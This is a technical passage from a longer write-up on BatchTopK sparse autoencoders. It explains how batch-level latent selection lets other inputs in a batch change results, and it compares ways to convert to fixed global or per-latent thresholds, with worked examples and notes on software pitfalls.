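The selection rule causes other problems, which would arise in any SAE that keeps selecting latents across the batch after training. How large these problems are in practice is an open question.

**Interference between prompts.** Suppose a researcher runs two prompts in one batch and intervenes in the model on the first, which raises the SAE's pre-activations there. The cut-off for the batch rises, and latents switch off on the second prompt, even though the intervention didn't touch it. An experiment that uses the second prompt as a control would then show an effect where there is none.

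Batch-dependent cut-offs can also distort attribution. Elimadi's method multiplies a gradient by the difference between a latent's activation on a prompt and on an altered copy. If the prompt and the copy passed through the batch selector in separate batches, the cut-offs could be 0.7 and 2.0. A latent with a pre-activation of 0.9 on both would then be active in the first batch and inactive in the second, so its activations would differby 0.9 even though its pre-activations were equal.

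**Later tokens affecting earlier ones.** In GPT-2 and similar language models, the activation at each position depends only on that token and the ones before it. If the tokens of one text form the batch, BatchTopK lets later tokens affect earlier ones. Adding a paragraph at the end changes the cut-off, which can change which latents are active on the first sentence. This also affects measurements of CE degradation, because the reconstruction at each position helps to predict the next token, and the cut-off already depends on that token's activation. The cut-off is a single number, so it probably leaks little information, but the test no longer measures prediction from earlier text alone.

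The same text can also activate different latents depending on how the model processes it. When generating text, a language model usually computes activations for one new token at a time, so an SAE attached to a single conversation has a batch of one token and acts as TopK. If the finished text is later passed through the model all at once, the SAE applies a single cut-off across all its tokens.

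*Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* reports an average L0 of 64.000 for its SAEs, with a standard deviation of 0.000 across five training runs. A fixed threshold would almost never match the target so exactly, so batch-level selection was probably still in use when these figures were computed. To characterize a latent, the paper compares the 30 molecules that activate it most with 30 on which it is inactive. The first group would be nearly the same however the molecules were batched, because the largest activations are kept, but the second may include molecules on which the latent would have been active in a different batch.

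Splitting a batch between two processors gives each half its own cut-off, unless the processors exchange activation values. Padding, the filler that brings texts to equal length, can also shift the cut-off. If padding positions count toward $n$ but activate few latents, more latents can be active on the real tokens.

Batch dependence is a problem for any use that requires a decision about a single input. *VFUSE* (2026) looks for latents that fire on hazardous proteins, and a latent would be of little use as a warning sign if its response to one protein depended on which others were in the batch. *VFUSE* therefore uses a single fixed threshold at inference, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, gives the same reason for this step. The fixed threshold removes the dependence completely, because the other inputs affected the result only through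 $\tau$. Stevens, whose published code for BatchTopK keeps such a threshold, compares its update to BatchNorm, which rescales a network's activations using the current batch's mean and variance during training and stored values afterward.

### Selectors that use the batch in other ways

A fixed threshold works for BatchTopK because one number carries all the influence of the batch. Related selectors don't always have this property.

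Ayonrinde also proposed Feature Choice, in which each latent has a quota of tokens and selects those in the batch on which its pre-activation is highest. The name and idea come from a routing method for mixture-of-experts models in which each expert selects the tokens it will process. Quotas vary because latents in existing SAEs fire at very unequal rates. Every latent fires in every batch, so none can die. But each latent has its own cut-off, which depends on far fewer values than BatchTopK's. Ayonrinde's experiments used 1,536 tokens per batch with 0.8% of latents active, so the average quota was about 12 tokens. A latent for a rare feature has to fill its quota even if the feature is absent from the batch, and a token processed alone would rank first for every latent.

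Sampled-SAE, which Oozeer and colleagues proposed to counter the "activation lottery", adds a second way for the batch to affect an input's active latents, because it also uses the batch to score latents and decide which ones may compete. The pool of competing latents has $k\ell$ members, where $\ell$ is adjustable. The experiments used 65,536 latents, $k = 60$ and batches of 4,096 tokens, with a new pool for every batch. At $\ell = 5$, all 4,096 tokens share a pool of only 300 latents. At $\ell = 1$, the pool has 60 latents, so BatchTopK chooses from exactly as many values as it is allowed to keep. It therefore removes nothing, and each token uses every latent in the pool that has a positive value for that token.

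When a pool of latents is selected for each batch, two batches containing the same input can each activate latents on it that the other does not. A latent can be the strongest on its token and still be set to zero because it was weak on the rest of the batch. One of the scoring rules gives every latent the same score and picks the pool at random, so the same batch could produce different codes on two passes.

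A fixed threshold can't reproduce this, since it doesn't depend on the pool. Oozeer and colleagues list reliance on batch statistics as a limitation of their method. Their training settings include a running threshold that starts at step 1,000, but they don't explain what happens to the pool at inference. If they choose a new pool for each evaluation batch, the codes still depend on the batch. If they drop the pool and apply the threshold to all latents, the selector they evaluate differs from the one they trained. With a small pool, BatchTopK must include weak values to fill its budget, so the threshold is low. At $\ell = 1$ it would be close to zero, and applying it to all 65,536 latents would let through nearly every positive pre-activation.

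Oozeer and colleagues attribute the increase they found in frequently firing latents to the pool, but if they evaluated with the threshold alone, a low threshold could have caused part of it.

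## Estimating one global threshold

To convert a BatchTopK SAE, a researcher keeps the trained weights but replaces the batch cut-off τ with one fixed number, θ. A latent then fires if its pre-activation is at least θ. Training produces many values of τ but no θ, so the researcher has to estimate θ. Bussmann and colleagues average the cut-offs of many batches. Another approach is to pool pre-activations from calibration data and choose the θ that gives the target average L0. Several software libraries instead keep a running average of the cut-offs during training.

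### Averaging the cut-offs of many batches

The original rule applies the batch selector to $B$ batches, finds the smallest positive value that survives in each, and averages these values:

$$\theta = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} \min\big\{a_{ij}^{(b)} : a_{ij}^{(b)} > 0\big\}.$$

$a_{ij}^{(b)}$ is latent $j$'s value on input $i$ of batch $b$ after selection. If the batch has enough positive pre-activations to fill its budget, the smallest positive value is the batch cut-off. The rule needs only unlabeled inputs and one stored number per batch. Bussmann and colleagues don't report how many batches they used.

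The two batches in the example have cut-offs of 2.0 and 0.7, so θ is their mean, 1.35. They contain five distinct inputs, because B appears in both. At this threshold, three latents fire on A, one on B, two on C, one on A′ and none on C′. That is seven active latents in total, or 1.4 per input, below the target of 2.

Part of this shortfall comes from the tiny batches. The smallest kept value lies at the top of the gap between kept and dropped values, which runs from 1.0 to 2.0 in the batch with A and C. In a batch that keeps 131,072 values, the gap is negligible. The rest of the shortfall arises because a plain average of the cut-offs doesn't account for small pre-activations being more common than large ones. Lowering the threshold from 1.35 to 0.7 would let in five more values, while raising it by the same amount, to 2.0, would remove only one.

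The formula is also easy to misread because Bussmann and colleagues use $z$ for the values after selection, while many papers use it for pre-activations. Someone who skips the selection step would find the smallest positive number in the whole table, which is 0.1 in both batches. With θ = 0.1, an average of 4.6 of the five latents would fire.

A batch with too few positive pre-activations causes a similar error. The selector then keeps every positive value, and the smallest may be close to zero. If nine batches in ten have a cut-off of 0.8 and the tenth has a minimum of 0.01, the average cut-off drops to 0.721.

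The result also depends on how the calibration data are divided into batches. The next table shows the rule applied to the same five inputs, batched in three ways, always with a budget of two latents per input.

| Grouping | Cut-offs | θ | Active latents per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each input alone | 4.0, 1.0, 2.5, 0.6, 0.7 | 1.76 | 1.2 |
| A, B, C and A′, B, C′ | 2.0, 0.7 | 1.35 | 1.4 |
| All five together | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.0 |

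### Choosing the threshold that gives the target L0

Putting all the calibration data into one batch amounts to choosing θ by its effect on L0. With $L_i(t)$ again standing for the number of pre-activations on input $i$ that are at least $t$, this method looks for the θ at which

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L_i(\theta) = k,$$

where $N$ is the number of calibration inputs. Since each input has $m$ pre-activations, θ is the value that a share $k/m$ of them reach, which statisticians call the $1 - k/m$ quantile. For the GPT-2 SAE with 12,288 latents and $k = 32$, that is the 99.74th percentile.

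In the example, the five inputs have 25 pre-activations in total and a budget of ten. The tenth-largest is 0.9 and the eleventh is 0.8, so any threshold between them keeps ten. A threshold of 0.85 gives three active latents on A, three on B, two on C and one each on A′ and C′, for an average of 2 per input.

Sorting all the pre-activations is impractical, because a million inputs to the GPT-2 SAE produce about 12 billion of them. A program can instead count how many fall into each of several thousand narrow bins, then add up the counts from the highest bin down until they reach $Nk$. It can also repeatedly halve a range of candidate thresholds. Average L0 never rises as the threshold goes up, so testing the midpoint shows which half to keep, and ten tests shrink the range about a thousandfold.

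The number of inputs required depends on how much L0 varies. For independent inputs, the sampling error in the mean L0 is about $\sqrt{V/N}$ latents, where $V$ is the variance of L0 across inputs and $N$ is the number of inputs. With the earlier guess of 20 for the standard deviation, a million inputs give an error of 0.02 latents. If the inputs come in texts of 128 tokens, with a correlation of 0.1 between the L0 values within a text, the error rises to about 0.07. With only 100 such texts, it would be 0.65, or 2% of a target of 32.

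The model card *BatchTopK sparse autoencoder over BrainLM token activations* describes the stored threshold as "frozen over the whole training matrix", which suggests a single cut-off for all 499,000 training tokens. These tokens come from 656 of the study's 936 subjects. The developers set the other 280 aside before any interpretability work, so the threshold, like the weights, doesn't depend on the people used for testing.

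A pooled quantile gives an average of $k$ active latents on the calibration data, even if those data are unsuitable. If computer code activates more latents than ordinary text at the same threshold, calibrating on code alone sets the threshold too high for ordinary text. Averaging batch cut-offs has the same weakness. Padding makes the threshold too low. If $k = 32$ and a quarter of the calibration positions are padding on which no latents fire, the real tokens must average 42.7 active latents for the overall average to be 32.

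Applying the quantile method to one latent at a time gives per-latent thresholds, a refinement that requires a target firing rate for each latent.

### Why large, similar batches give the same answer

The average cut-off and the pooled quantile differ much less in real SAEs than in the example. If every batch is a large sample from the same mixture of texts, each batch's cut-off is close to the pooled quantile, so the average cut-off is too.

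A second-order approximation gives the size of the remaining difference. As before, let $g$ be the density of pre-activations. For independent inputs, with θ the pooled quantile,

$$\mathbb{E}[\tau] - \theta \approx \frac{1}{2}\,\text{Var}(\tau)\left(\frac{V'(\theta)}{V(\theta)} - \frac{g'(\theta)}{g(\theta)}\right).$$

Small pre-activations are more common than large ones, so $g'$ is usually negative and the second term raises the average cut-off relative to the quantile. The first term usually lowers it, because L0 tends to vary less between inputs when the threshold is high. Averaging the cut-offs can therefore leave too few latents active, or too many.

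Averaging the batch cut-offs can give a threshold that lets too many latents fire. Suppose two kinds of batch, P and Q, are equally common, and the average number of latents per input above a threshold $t$ is $16 \cdot 2^{-t}$ in P and $64 \cdot 2^{-t}$ in Q. With $k = 2$, the cut-offs are 3 and 5, which average 4. At that threshold, one latent per input fires in P and four in Q, an average of 2.5. The pooled quantile, which gives the intended average of 2, is 4.32. The average cut-off is therefore 0.32 below the quantile, compared with 0.35 under the approximation.

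The difference is proportional to the variance of the cut-offs, so doubling the batch size halves the difference if the inputs are independent. Averaging over more batches of the same size doesn't reduce it. If latent counts decline with the threshold as they do in P and Q, and L0 has a standard deviation of 20, the average cut-off leaves about 0.4 latents too many active per input with batches of 16, and 0.0015 too many with batches of 4,096.

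Both figures assume shuffled tokens. If each calibration batch comes from a single text and tokens in a text have a correlation of 0.1, the excess is about 0.6 latents even with batches of 4,096. A researcher who averages cut-offs should therefore shuffle the calibration data as in training. The pooled quantile doesn't depend on how the data are divided into batches, so it is safer when shuffling is inconvenient.

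### Keeping a running average during training

Training computes a cut-off at every step anyway, so software can estimate θ at almost no cost by updating a stored value:

$$\theta_t = (1-w)\,\theta_{t-1} + w\,\tau_t ,$$

where $w$ is the weight on the new cut-off. This method needs no separate calibration data, and the shuffled training batches are the right kind of batch to average over.

However, the starting value can distort the result. If the stored threshold starts at 0 and the cut-off stays at τ, then after $t$ steps

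$$\theta_t = \tau\,\big(1 - (1-w)^t\big).$$

With $w = 0.1$, the estimate reaches 99.5% of the true value after 50 steps. With $w = 0.001$, it reaches only 63% after 1,000 steps and takes about 5,300 to reach 99.5%. The slower convergence makes no difference in a run of 244,000 steps like those of Bussmann and colleagues. But a trial run on 10 million tokens, with batches of 4,096, has about 2,440 steps and would finish with a threshold 9% too low.

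In the example, a running average with $w = 0.1$ that starts at 0 is 0.2 after the batch with cut-off 2.0 and 0.25 after the batch with cut-off 0.7. If the two batches keep alternating, it eventually moves between 1.38 and 1.32, close to the plain average of 1.35. Two simple ways to remove the start-up error are to use the first cut-off as the starting value or to divide the estimate by $1 - (1-w)^t$, a correction that the Adam optimizer applies to its running averages.

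A small $w$ also makes the estimate respond slowly to changes in the encoder. If the cut-off changes by a steady amount at each step, the running average lags behind it by $(1-w)/w$ steps, which is 9 for $w = 0.1$ and 999 for $w = 0.001$. If the cut-off falls evenly from 1.0 to 0.8 over the last 10,000 steps of training, the final threshold is about 0.0002 too high for $w = 0.1$ and 0.02 too high for $w = 0.001$, so slightly too few latents fire.

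The lag disappears if the weights stop changing before training ends. In *Training SAEs*, Stevens recommends gradually lowering the learning rate to zero, which has roughly this effect. With a constant learning rate, the threshold may still be changing when training stops.

A smaller $w$ reduces noise. If successive cut-offs vary independently around a fixed value, the running average is about as precise as a plain average of $(2-w)/w$ batches, which is 19 batches for $w = 0.1$ and 1,999 for $w = 0.001$. Large mixed batches leave little noise to remove, so $w = 0.001$ seems needlessly slow for them. With 4,096 independent inputs, $w = 0.1$ already reduces the noise to 0.07 latents per input, from the 0.3 estimated earlier.

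### Estimating the threshold after training

Freezing the weights and then estimating θ on new batches removes both the lag and the start-up error. Elimadi did this for the SAEs trained on two versions of GPT-2 Small, applying the original averaging rule to held-out batches. One version had ordinary additional training, while the other, called robust, had adversarial training, which uses small changes to the model's internal word representations chosen to raise its loss.

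Elimadi trained three SAEs on each version, with a different random seed for each.

| Version of GPT-2 Small | Seed 42 | Seed 43 | Seed 44 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.785 | 0.783 | 0.787 |
| Robust | 0.741 | 0.742 | 0.743 |

Within each version, the highest and lowest thresholds differ by about 0.5% or less. This spread includes differences between the trained SAEs and any error in estimating θ, so both must have been small here, although three seeds per version is a small sample. The thresholds of the two versions differ by about 5.5%, at least ten times the spread within either, so copying a threshold from one version's SAE to the other's would introduce a far larger error than estimating a new one.

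These thresholds are low relative to the inputs. Elimadi scaled every input to a length of $\sqrt{768}$, about 27.7, and gave every decoder column a length of 1. At a threshold of 0.785, a latent can fire when its contribution to the reconstruction is only 2.8% as long as the input.

Elimadi's held-out set has 10 million tokens, enough for about 2,400 batches of the size used in training. Elimadi also used data from this set to measure the SAEs' errors. Calibrating and testing on the same data is usually bad practice, but the risk of overfitting is small here because only one number is estimated from so many tokens.

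### What published software does

SAELens, a library for training and analyzing SAEs, trains with the batch selector and saves the result as a JumpReLU SAE so that the model works consistently on batches of any size (Decode Research's documentation, *Training Sparse Autoencoders*). It does the same for Matryoshka BatchTopK SAEs, which train nested groups of latents to reconstruct the input. The JumpReLU label in the saved file can mislead people, because the thresholds all come from one global value rather than being learned individually.

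Other software keeps a running threshold inside the SAE. One example is the dictionary_learning library, which Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025) used in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* to train SAEs on models that process images and text. They published a copy of the library's source with their code. The Kempner Institute's overcomplete library and the short example by Stevens also update a threshold during training.

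| Software | Starting value | Weight on the new cut-off | When the threshold applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| dictionary_learning | −1, meaning not yet set | 0.001 by default | By default, in any mode |
| Stevens's code | 0 | `momentum`, chosen by the user | In evaluation mode |
| overcomplete | Not documented | Unclear: `threshold_momentum` is 0.9 by default | In evaluation mode |

The copy of dictionary_learning avoids the start-up error. It ignores roughly the first 1,000 steps, takes the next cut-off as the initial threshold and averages from there. It also updates the threshold in 32-bit precision, even if the rest of training uses less. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, adjacent values between 0.5 and 1 are about 0.004 apart. If a new cut-off has a weight of 0.001 and differs from the stored threshold by 0.1, it should move the threshold by 0.0001, but rounding would erase the change.

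### Reversed momentum

"Momentum" can mean either the weight on the new value or the weight on the old value. In PyTorch's BatchNorm, it is the weight on the new value, with a default of 0.1, and Stevens follows this convention. In optimizers, it is usually the weight on the old value, and 0.9 is typical. The corresponding setting in dictionary_learning, `threshold_beta`, is also the weight on the old value, with a default of 0.999.

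Copying 0.999 from dictionary_learning into Stevens's code would make the threshold almost equal to the cut-off of the last training batch. The mistake might go unnoticed if that batch were large and well mixed, but a small final batch could produce a badly wrong threshold. The overcomplete documentation doesn't specify whether its 0.9 is the weight on the old value or the new one. The estimate is as precise as an average over 19 batches if 0.9 is the weight on the old value, but only slightly more precise than the cut-off from a single batch if it is the weight on the new one.

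Because `top_k` in overcomplete is a total for the whole batch, a change in batch size can also distort the threshold. If the last batch of a pass through the data is half full and `top_k` stays the same, the SAE keeps twice as many latents per input in that batch. The cut-off therefore falls just before training ends, when a running average gives that batch the most weight.

### A zero threshold and the wrong mode

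In Stevens's code, the selector becomes a plain ReLU in evaluation mode if the threshold is still 0 or below. The copy of dictionary_learning has the same effect, since every positive value exceeds a threshold of −1. In that library, this happens if a run ends, or someone evaluates the SAE, before the threshold updates begin. In a large SAE, hundreds or thousands of latents might then fire instead of 32, with no error message.

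The problem does not appear in the dictionary_learning training log, because the code records the target $k$ as the "effective L0" at every step without counting the active latents. The library's separate evaluation function does count them, using the fixed threshold.

PyTorch models are in training mode until the user calls `.eval()`. Stevens's code and overcomplete apply the fixed threshold only after that call. A user who forgets it is still using the batch selector, so the results still have the dependence on other inputs that conversion is meant to remove.

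In Stevens's code, running the SAE in training mode also changes the stored threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.85, $w = 0.1$ and $k = 2$, and a user passes in input A alone. The selector keeps 5.0 and 4.0, and the update moves the threshold to $0.9 \times 0.85 + 0.1 \times 4.0 = 1.165$. Switching to evaluation mode afterward doesn't restore the old value. Disabling gradients doesn't prevent the change, because the code updates the threshold without using them.

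Stevens's code doesn't apply a ReLU before selecting the largest values, so when positive pre-activations are scarce, it can keep negative values in training that it would never keep at inference. The code is also supposed to check that at least one kept value is positive before taking the minimum. The check uses "greater than or equal to zero" instead of "greater than zero", so it always passes, and a batch with no positive values would stop the program with an error.

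Published code also tends to use a strict comparison, which drops a value exactly equal to the threshold. In the example with all five inputs in one batch, θ is 0.9, so a strict comparison would drop B's 0.9 and lower the average from 2.0 to 1.8. Such ties have almost no effect in a large SAE.

### Matching the scale of the inputs

A threshold applies only to inputs on the same scale as those used to estimate it. Multiplying all inputs and both biases by $c$ also multiplies every pre-activation by $c$, so the right threshold becomes $c\,\theta$. The `scale_biases` function in dictionary_learning multiplies the threshold and the biases by the same factor, so a user can train on scaled activations and then adjust the SAE to accept the model's original ones.

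A mistake in input scaling can go unnoticed with BatchTopK. Ignoring biases, doubling every input doubles every pre-activation without changing their order, so BatchTopK selects the same latents. But the number of latents above a fixed threshold can change. If the five inputs in the example were twice as large, a threshold of 0.85 would select 2.8 latents per input instead of 2. If they were half as large, it would select 1.2.

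Software and papers differ in how they scale inputs. Stevens recommends one constant for the whole dataset, chosen so that the average input has length $\sqrt{d}$. The BrainLM developers subtract a mean and divide by a scale, both stored in the same file as the threshold. Elimadi rescales each input by its own length, which requires no stored constant. In SAELens, users choose the method with the `normalize_activations` setting, and anyone who loads the SAE elsewhere has to apply the same method.

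The evaluation code in dictionary_learning has an optional setting, off by default, that divides the inputs by the average length in the current batch. With this setting on, which latents are active for an input again depends on the other inputs in the batch, even though the threshold is fixed. Suppose one input in a batch of 128 is 50 times as long as the others, which are all the same length. It raises the average by 38%, so the other inputs shrink by 28% and their latents that were just above the threshold switch off.

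Rescaling the decoder columns to length one after training changes the scale of each latent's pre-activations, so each latent's threshold has to change by the same factor. If the columns had different lengths, a single global threshold no longer reproduces the original selection.

Two quick tests catch most of these mistakes. First, the average L0 on new inputs from the usual distribution should be close to $k$. A zero threshold or a serious scaling error would move it far from $k$. Second, an input should activate the same latents, apart from rounding differences, whether it is processed alone or in a large batch. If it doesn't, the batch selector is probably still on, or the scaling depends on the batch.

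## Giving each latent its own threshold

The standard conversion uses one global threshold. A refinement gives each latent $j$ its own threshold $\theta_j$, chosen so that the latent fires as often as it did under the batch selector.

### Matching firing rates

Run the batch selector over $N$ calibration inputs and count how often each latent fires. Then choose $\theta_j$ so that the same number of latent $j$'s pre-activations reach it:

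$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[z_{ij} \ge \theta_j] \;=\; \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[a_{ij} > 0] .$$

If a latent fired 500 times, $\theta_j$ lies between its 500th and 501st largest pre-activations. The matched firing rates add up to $k$ on the calibration data, so the average L0 needs no further adjustment. A global threshold chosen by quantile also gives an average L0 of $k$, but individual latents can fire more or less often than they did under BatchTopK.

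Latent 2 from the earlier example shows what the matching preserves. Its pre-activations are the second number in each row of the two batches.

| Batch | Input | Latent 2 | BatchTopK | Fixed threshold of 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 4.0 | on | on |
| 1 | B | 1.0 | off | on |
| 1 | C | 2.5 | on | on |
| 2 | A′ | 0.6 | off | off |
| 2 | B | 1.0 | on | on |
| 2 | C′ | 0.7 | on | off |

BatchTopK activates the latent four times in six, and so does any threshold between 0.7 and 1.0. The two rules give different results for B in the first batch and for C′, but the rates match because one extra firing offsets one missing firing.

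### The calibration in MetaSAEs

Levinson used this method to count co-firing in SAEs with 20,480 latents and $k = 64$, trained on layer 20 of GPT-2 Large. Levinson computed the thresholds from 5 million tokens, then ran 35 million fresh tokens through the SAEs and counted latent $j$ as firing whenever its pre-activation exceeded $\theta_j$.

Levinson calls the criterion "equal error rate", but in detector testing that term normally means the setting at which the share of negatives wrongly flagged equals the share of positives missed. Levinson's criterion matches firing rates, which makes the *numbers* of the two errors equal, with BatchTopK's decisions as the reference. The two settings are far apart for a sparse latent. The average latent here fires on one token in 320, so it has 319 negatives for every positive. If both error rates were 0.1%, then for every 1,000 BatchTopK firings the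 threshold would miss one and add 319, and the latent would fire about 32% too often. An implementation of the method therefore needs to match the counts, which a standard equal-error-rate routine does not do.

The fixed thresholds turn each latent into a yes-or-no variable. For two latents that fire $N_1$ and $N_2$ times in $N$ tokens, and together $N_{11}$ times, the phi coefficient is

$$\varphi = \frac{N\,N_{11} - N_1 N_2}{\sqrt{N_1(N-N_1)\,N_2(N-N_2)}} .$$

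Two average latents each fire about 109,000 times in 35 million tokens and would coincide about 342 times by chance, so a few borderline decisions hardly matter. Two latents that each fire once in 100,000 tokens fire only 350 times each and should almost never coincide by chance. One shared token gives them a $\varphi$ of about 0.0029, which is above the average absolute value of 0.00227 in Levinson's baseline SAE. For such pairs, the exact threshold can determine the result. Levinson found no long tail of rarely firing latents in the SAE trained with the new method, so there may have been few such pairs.

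Levinson didn't repeat the count with a global threshold, so the paper can't show that individual thresholds made the count more accurate. Levinson also doesn't report how often the fixed thresholds agree with BatchTopK on a given token, or how well the SAE reconstructs its inputs with them. Levinson says BatchTopK enforces the L0 of 64, so the published reconstruction errors were probably measured using BatchTopK.

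Fixed thresholds can give an average L0 above or below 64 on new text, so the firing rates on the 35 million tokens could have served as a partial check. Levinson says the mean rate is the same for both SAEs by construction, but that holds only when BatchTopK selects the activations or when the rate is measured on the calibration tokens.

The co-firing results also show an unexplained difference between the baseline and four other SAEs trained in the ordinary way. Those four had an average coefficient of 0.00215, with a spread of only 0.00001, and the baseline's coefficient was 0.00012 higher. That gap is more than half the size of the reported improvement. Levinson doesn't say whether all of the SAEs were calibrated the same way.

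### When a latent needs a different threshold

Under BatchTopK, all latents in a batch face the same cut-off, and this keeps the matched thresholds close together. Suppose batch $b$ has cut-off $\tau_b$, and let $g_{jb}$ be the density of latent $j$'s pre-activations near the cut-off in that batch. Replacing $\tau_b$ with $\theta_j$ changes the latent's firings per input by about $g_{jb}(\tau_b - \theta_j)$. For its overall rate to stay the same, these changes must cancel across batches, which gives

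$$\theta_j \approx \frac{\sum_b g_{jb}\,\tau_b}{\sum_b g_{jb}} .$$

So $\theta_j$ is an average of the batch cut-offs, weighted by how many borderline pre-activations the latent has in each batch. If these are spread evenly across batches, $\theta_j$ is the plain average, which Bussmann and colleagues use for every latent. It differs from the plain average only when the borderline pre-activations are concentrated in batches with unusually high or low cut-offs.

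The cut-off varies little between large shuffled batches. With 4,096 independent inputs and the earlier guess for the variation in L0, a typical change in the cut-off adds or removes about 1% of the active latents. Even a latent whose borderline cases all fell in batches with a cut-off one standard deviation too high would fire only about 1% more often under the global threshold, if its pre-activations thin out at the usual rate. *BatchTopK*, the forum post that first presented the method, describes the batch rule as a noisier version of the same threshold. On that view, rate matching mostly re-estimates $\theta$ separately for each latent.

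Unshuffled batches can produce real differences between latents' matched thresholds. The two kinds of batch described earlier, P and Q, had cut-offs of 3 and 5 and a pooled threshold of 4.32. If P is prose and Q is computer code, a latent that fires only on prose gets a matched threshold of 3, and one that fires only on code gets 5. If the number of pre-activations above the threshold halves with each unit the threshold rises, as in the original example, the pooled threshold makes the prose latent fire 60% less often than it did under the batch rule, and the code latent 60% more often.

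This difference arises because prose and code were in separate batches during calibration. Training batches mixed the two, so the same cut-off applied to both latents, and the difference isn't evidence that they need different thresholds. Levinson doesn't describe how the calibration batches were made up, so the matched thresholds could include some of this effect. Shuffling the calibration tokens as in training removes it.

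Latents whose decoder columns differ in length need different thresholds, but these can be computed from a single global threshold without calibrating each latent separately. *Llama Scope* (2024), a collection of TopK SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B, lets the column lengths vary and ranks latents by pre-activation times column length. If a BatchTopK SAE used this score, a cut-off of $\theta$ on the score would be a cut-off of $\theta / \|d_j\|$ on latent $j$'s pre-activation. With $\theta = 0.8$, a latent with a column of length 2 would have a threshold of 0.4, and one with a column of length 0.5 would have a threshold of 1.6.

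### Too few firings to calibrate on

Estimating $\theta_j$ uses the pre-activations of only one latent, while estimating a global threshold uses those of every latent. If firings are independent, a latent with firing rate $r_j$ fires about $N r_j$ times in $N$ tokens, with a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{N r_j}$. The relative error of its measured rate is therefore about $1/\sqrt{N r_j}$.

| Latent fires once in | Expected firings in 5 million tokens | Relative error of the rate |
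|---|---|---|
| 320 tokens | 15,625 | 0.8% |
| 10,000 tokens | 500 | 4.5% |
| 100,000 tokens | 50 | 14% |
| 1,000,000 tokens | 5 | 45% |

Firings also tend to cluster, since a latent for an obscure subject may fire several times in the one text that mentions it. If the 50 firings come in groups of five, they amount to ten independent events, and the error rises from 14% to 32%. Without clustering, reducing the error to 1% takes 10,000 firings. This latent needs about a billion tokens to fire that often, as many as Bussmann and colleagues used for training.

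Most of this error cancels if the rate and the threshold come from the same tokens, as Levinson's description suggests. Suppose the cut-off is constant and the sample happens to contain 57 firings instead of 50. The 57 largest pre-activations are then exactly those above the cut-off, so the matched threshold is still next to it. The remaining uncertainty is the gap between neighboring pre-activations, which corresponds to about one firing in 50, or 2%. If the rate and the threshold come from different tokens, both samples contribute error, and the combined error is about 20%.

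Even 2% is more than the roughly 1% that a global threshold would get wrong in the unfavorable case above. For rare latents in a well-shuffled calibration set, individual thresholds probably add more error than they remove.

Latents that never fire during calibration are a harder problem. A latent that fires on average once in 5 million tokens has a 37% chance of never firing in a sample of that size. Any threshold above its largest pre-activation in the sample then satisfies the matching rule, and one set too high would stop the latent from ever firing. Using the global threshold for latents with few firings, say under 1,000, avoids this with little downside.

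### Rates, decisions and reconstruction

Matching firing rates suits work that counts firings, like Levinson's. A different $\theta_j$ is needed if the goal is for the same latents to fire in the converted SAE as in the trained one on each input. For latent 2 in the example, a threshold of 0.65 disagrees with BatchTopK once and 0.85 disagrees twice, but at 0.65 the latent fires five times instead of four. Minimizing disagreements gives a weighted median of the batch cut-offs, while matching rates gives something close to a weighted mean. The two are nearly equal when the batches are shuffled.

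No fixed threshold can reproduce every BatchTopK decision. With the same pre-activation of 1.0, B is on in one batch and off in the other, so any threshold gets one of them wrong. Perfect agreement may not be desirable anyway, since the disagreements come from the batch's influence, which conversion is supposed to remove.

Neither kind of matching tries to improve the reconstruction. Both take BatchTopK's behavior as the standard, and if the shared cut-off let through too many weak activations of some latent, a matched threshold would do the same. Better reconstruction at the same L0 needs a criterion that includes the error. Rajamanoharan and colleagues derived one for JumpReLU, whose loss adds a price $\lambda$ for each active latent to the squared error. Averaged over inputs, that loss changes with the threshold as

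$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[\text{loss}]}{\partial \theta_j} = \big(G_j - \lambda\big)\, p_j(\theta_j),$$

where $p_j$ is the density of latent $j$'s pre-activations and $G_j$ is the average amount by which keeping the latent lowers the squared error when its pre-activation is right at the threshold. If $G_j$ exceeds $\lambda$, borderline activations are worth more than they cost and gradient descent lowers $\theta_j$. If $G_j$ is smaller, the threshold rises. The firing rate doesn't appear in the formula as a target.

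In the idealized case of perpendicular decoder columns, the best threshold is again $\sqrt{\lambda}$ for every latent. Individual thresholds can help only outside this case, for example when some latents' weak activations are mostly noise.

Like the batch cut-off, $\theta_j$ gets no ordinary gradient from a single batch, so Rajamanoharan and colleagues estimate the gradient of the average loss from pre-activations in a narrow window around the threshold. This needs even more data than matching rates does. If a rare latent fires 50 times in 5 million tokens, a window that catches 1% of those would contain 0.5 firings on average.

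### Fine-tuning thresholds after conversion

No one appears to have published work that trains a BatchTopK SAE, converts it and then fine-tunes its thresholds by gradient descent. The SAELens guide describes no such step between BatchTopK training and saving the JumpReLU model. Researchers who want learned thresholds can train a JumpReLU SAE from the start, as *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) did for Qwen3 models.

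Yin, Townsend and colleagues (2026) report the closest experiment in *Rational Sparse Autoencoder*. They start from a trained ReLU, JumpReLU or TopK SAE and replace its selector with a trainable ratio of two polynomials, shared by all latents. For a TopK SAE, they first approximate the selector with a single threshold, the average over tokens of the $k$-th largest pre-activation. They freeze the encoder and decoder and fit the new function to the old selector's output. For JumpReLU and TopK, the resulting reconstruction error is within 1–3% of the original SAE's. They then retrain all the weights while holding L0 at its original value.

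The retrained SAEs reconstructed better than the originals at the same L0, after at most about 25 minutes of training on one consumer graphics card. Further training after conversion evidently takes little compute and can help. But Yin and colleagues also change every weight and the shape of the selector, so their results don't isolate the effect of moving thresholds. They didn't test BatchTopK.

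A BatchTopK SAE also has a partial substitute for individual thresholds in its encoder bias. If $w_j$ is latent $j$'s row of the encoder matrix, the latent fires when

$$w_j \cdot x \ge \theta - b_j ,$$

so each latent has its own bar for how strongly the input must match it, even with a global $\theta$. Training sets $b_j$ by gradient. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, found that these biases vary much more in BatchTopK SAEs than in JumpReLU SAEs. They suspect that this is because BatchTopK's threshold receives no gradient. The bias is an imperfect substitute, because, as with a ReLU, changing it also changes the latent's value whenever it fires.

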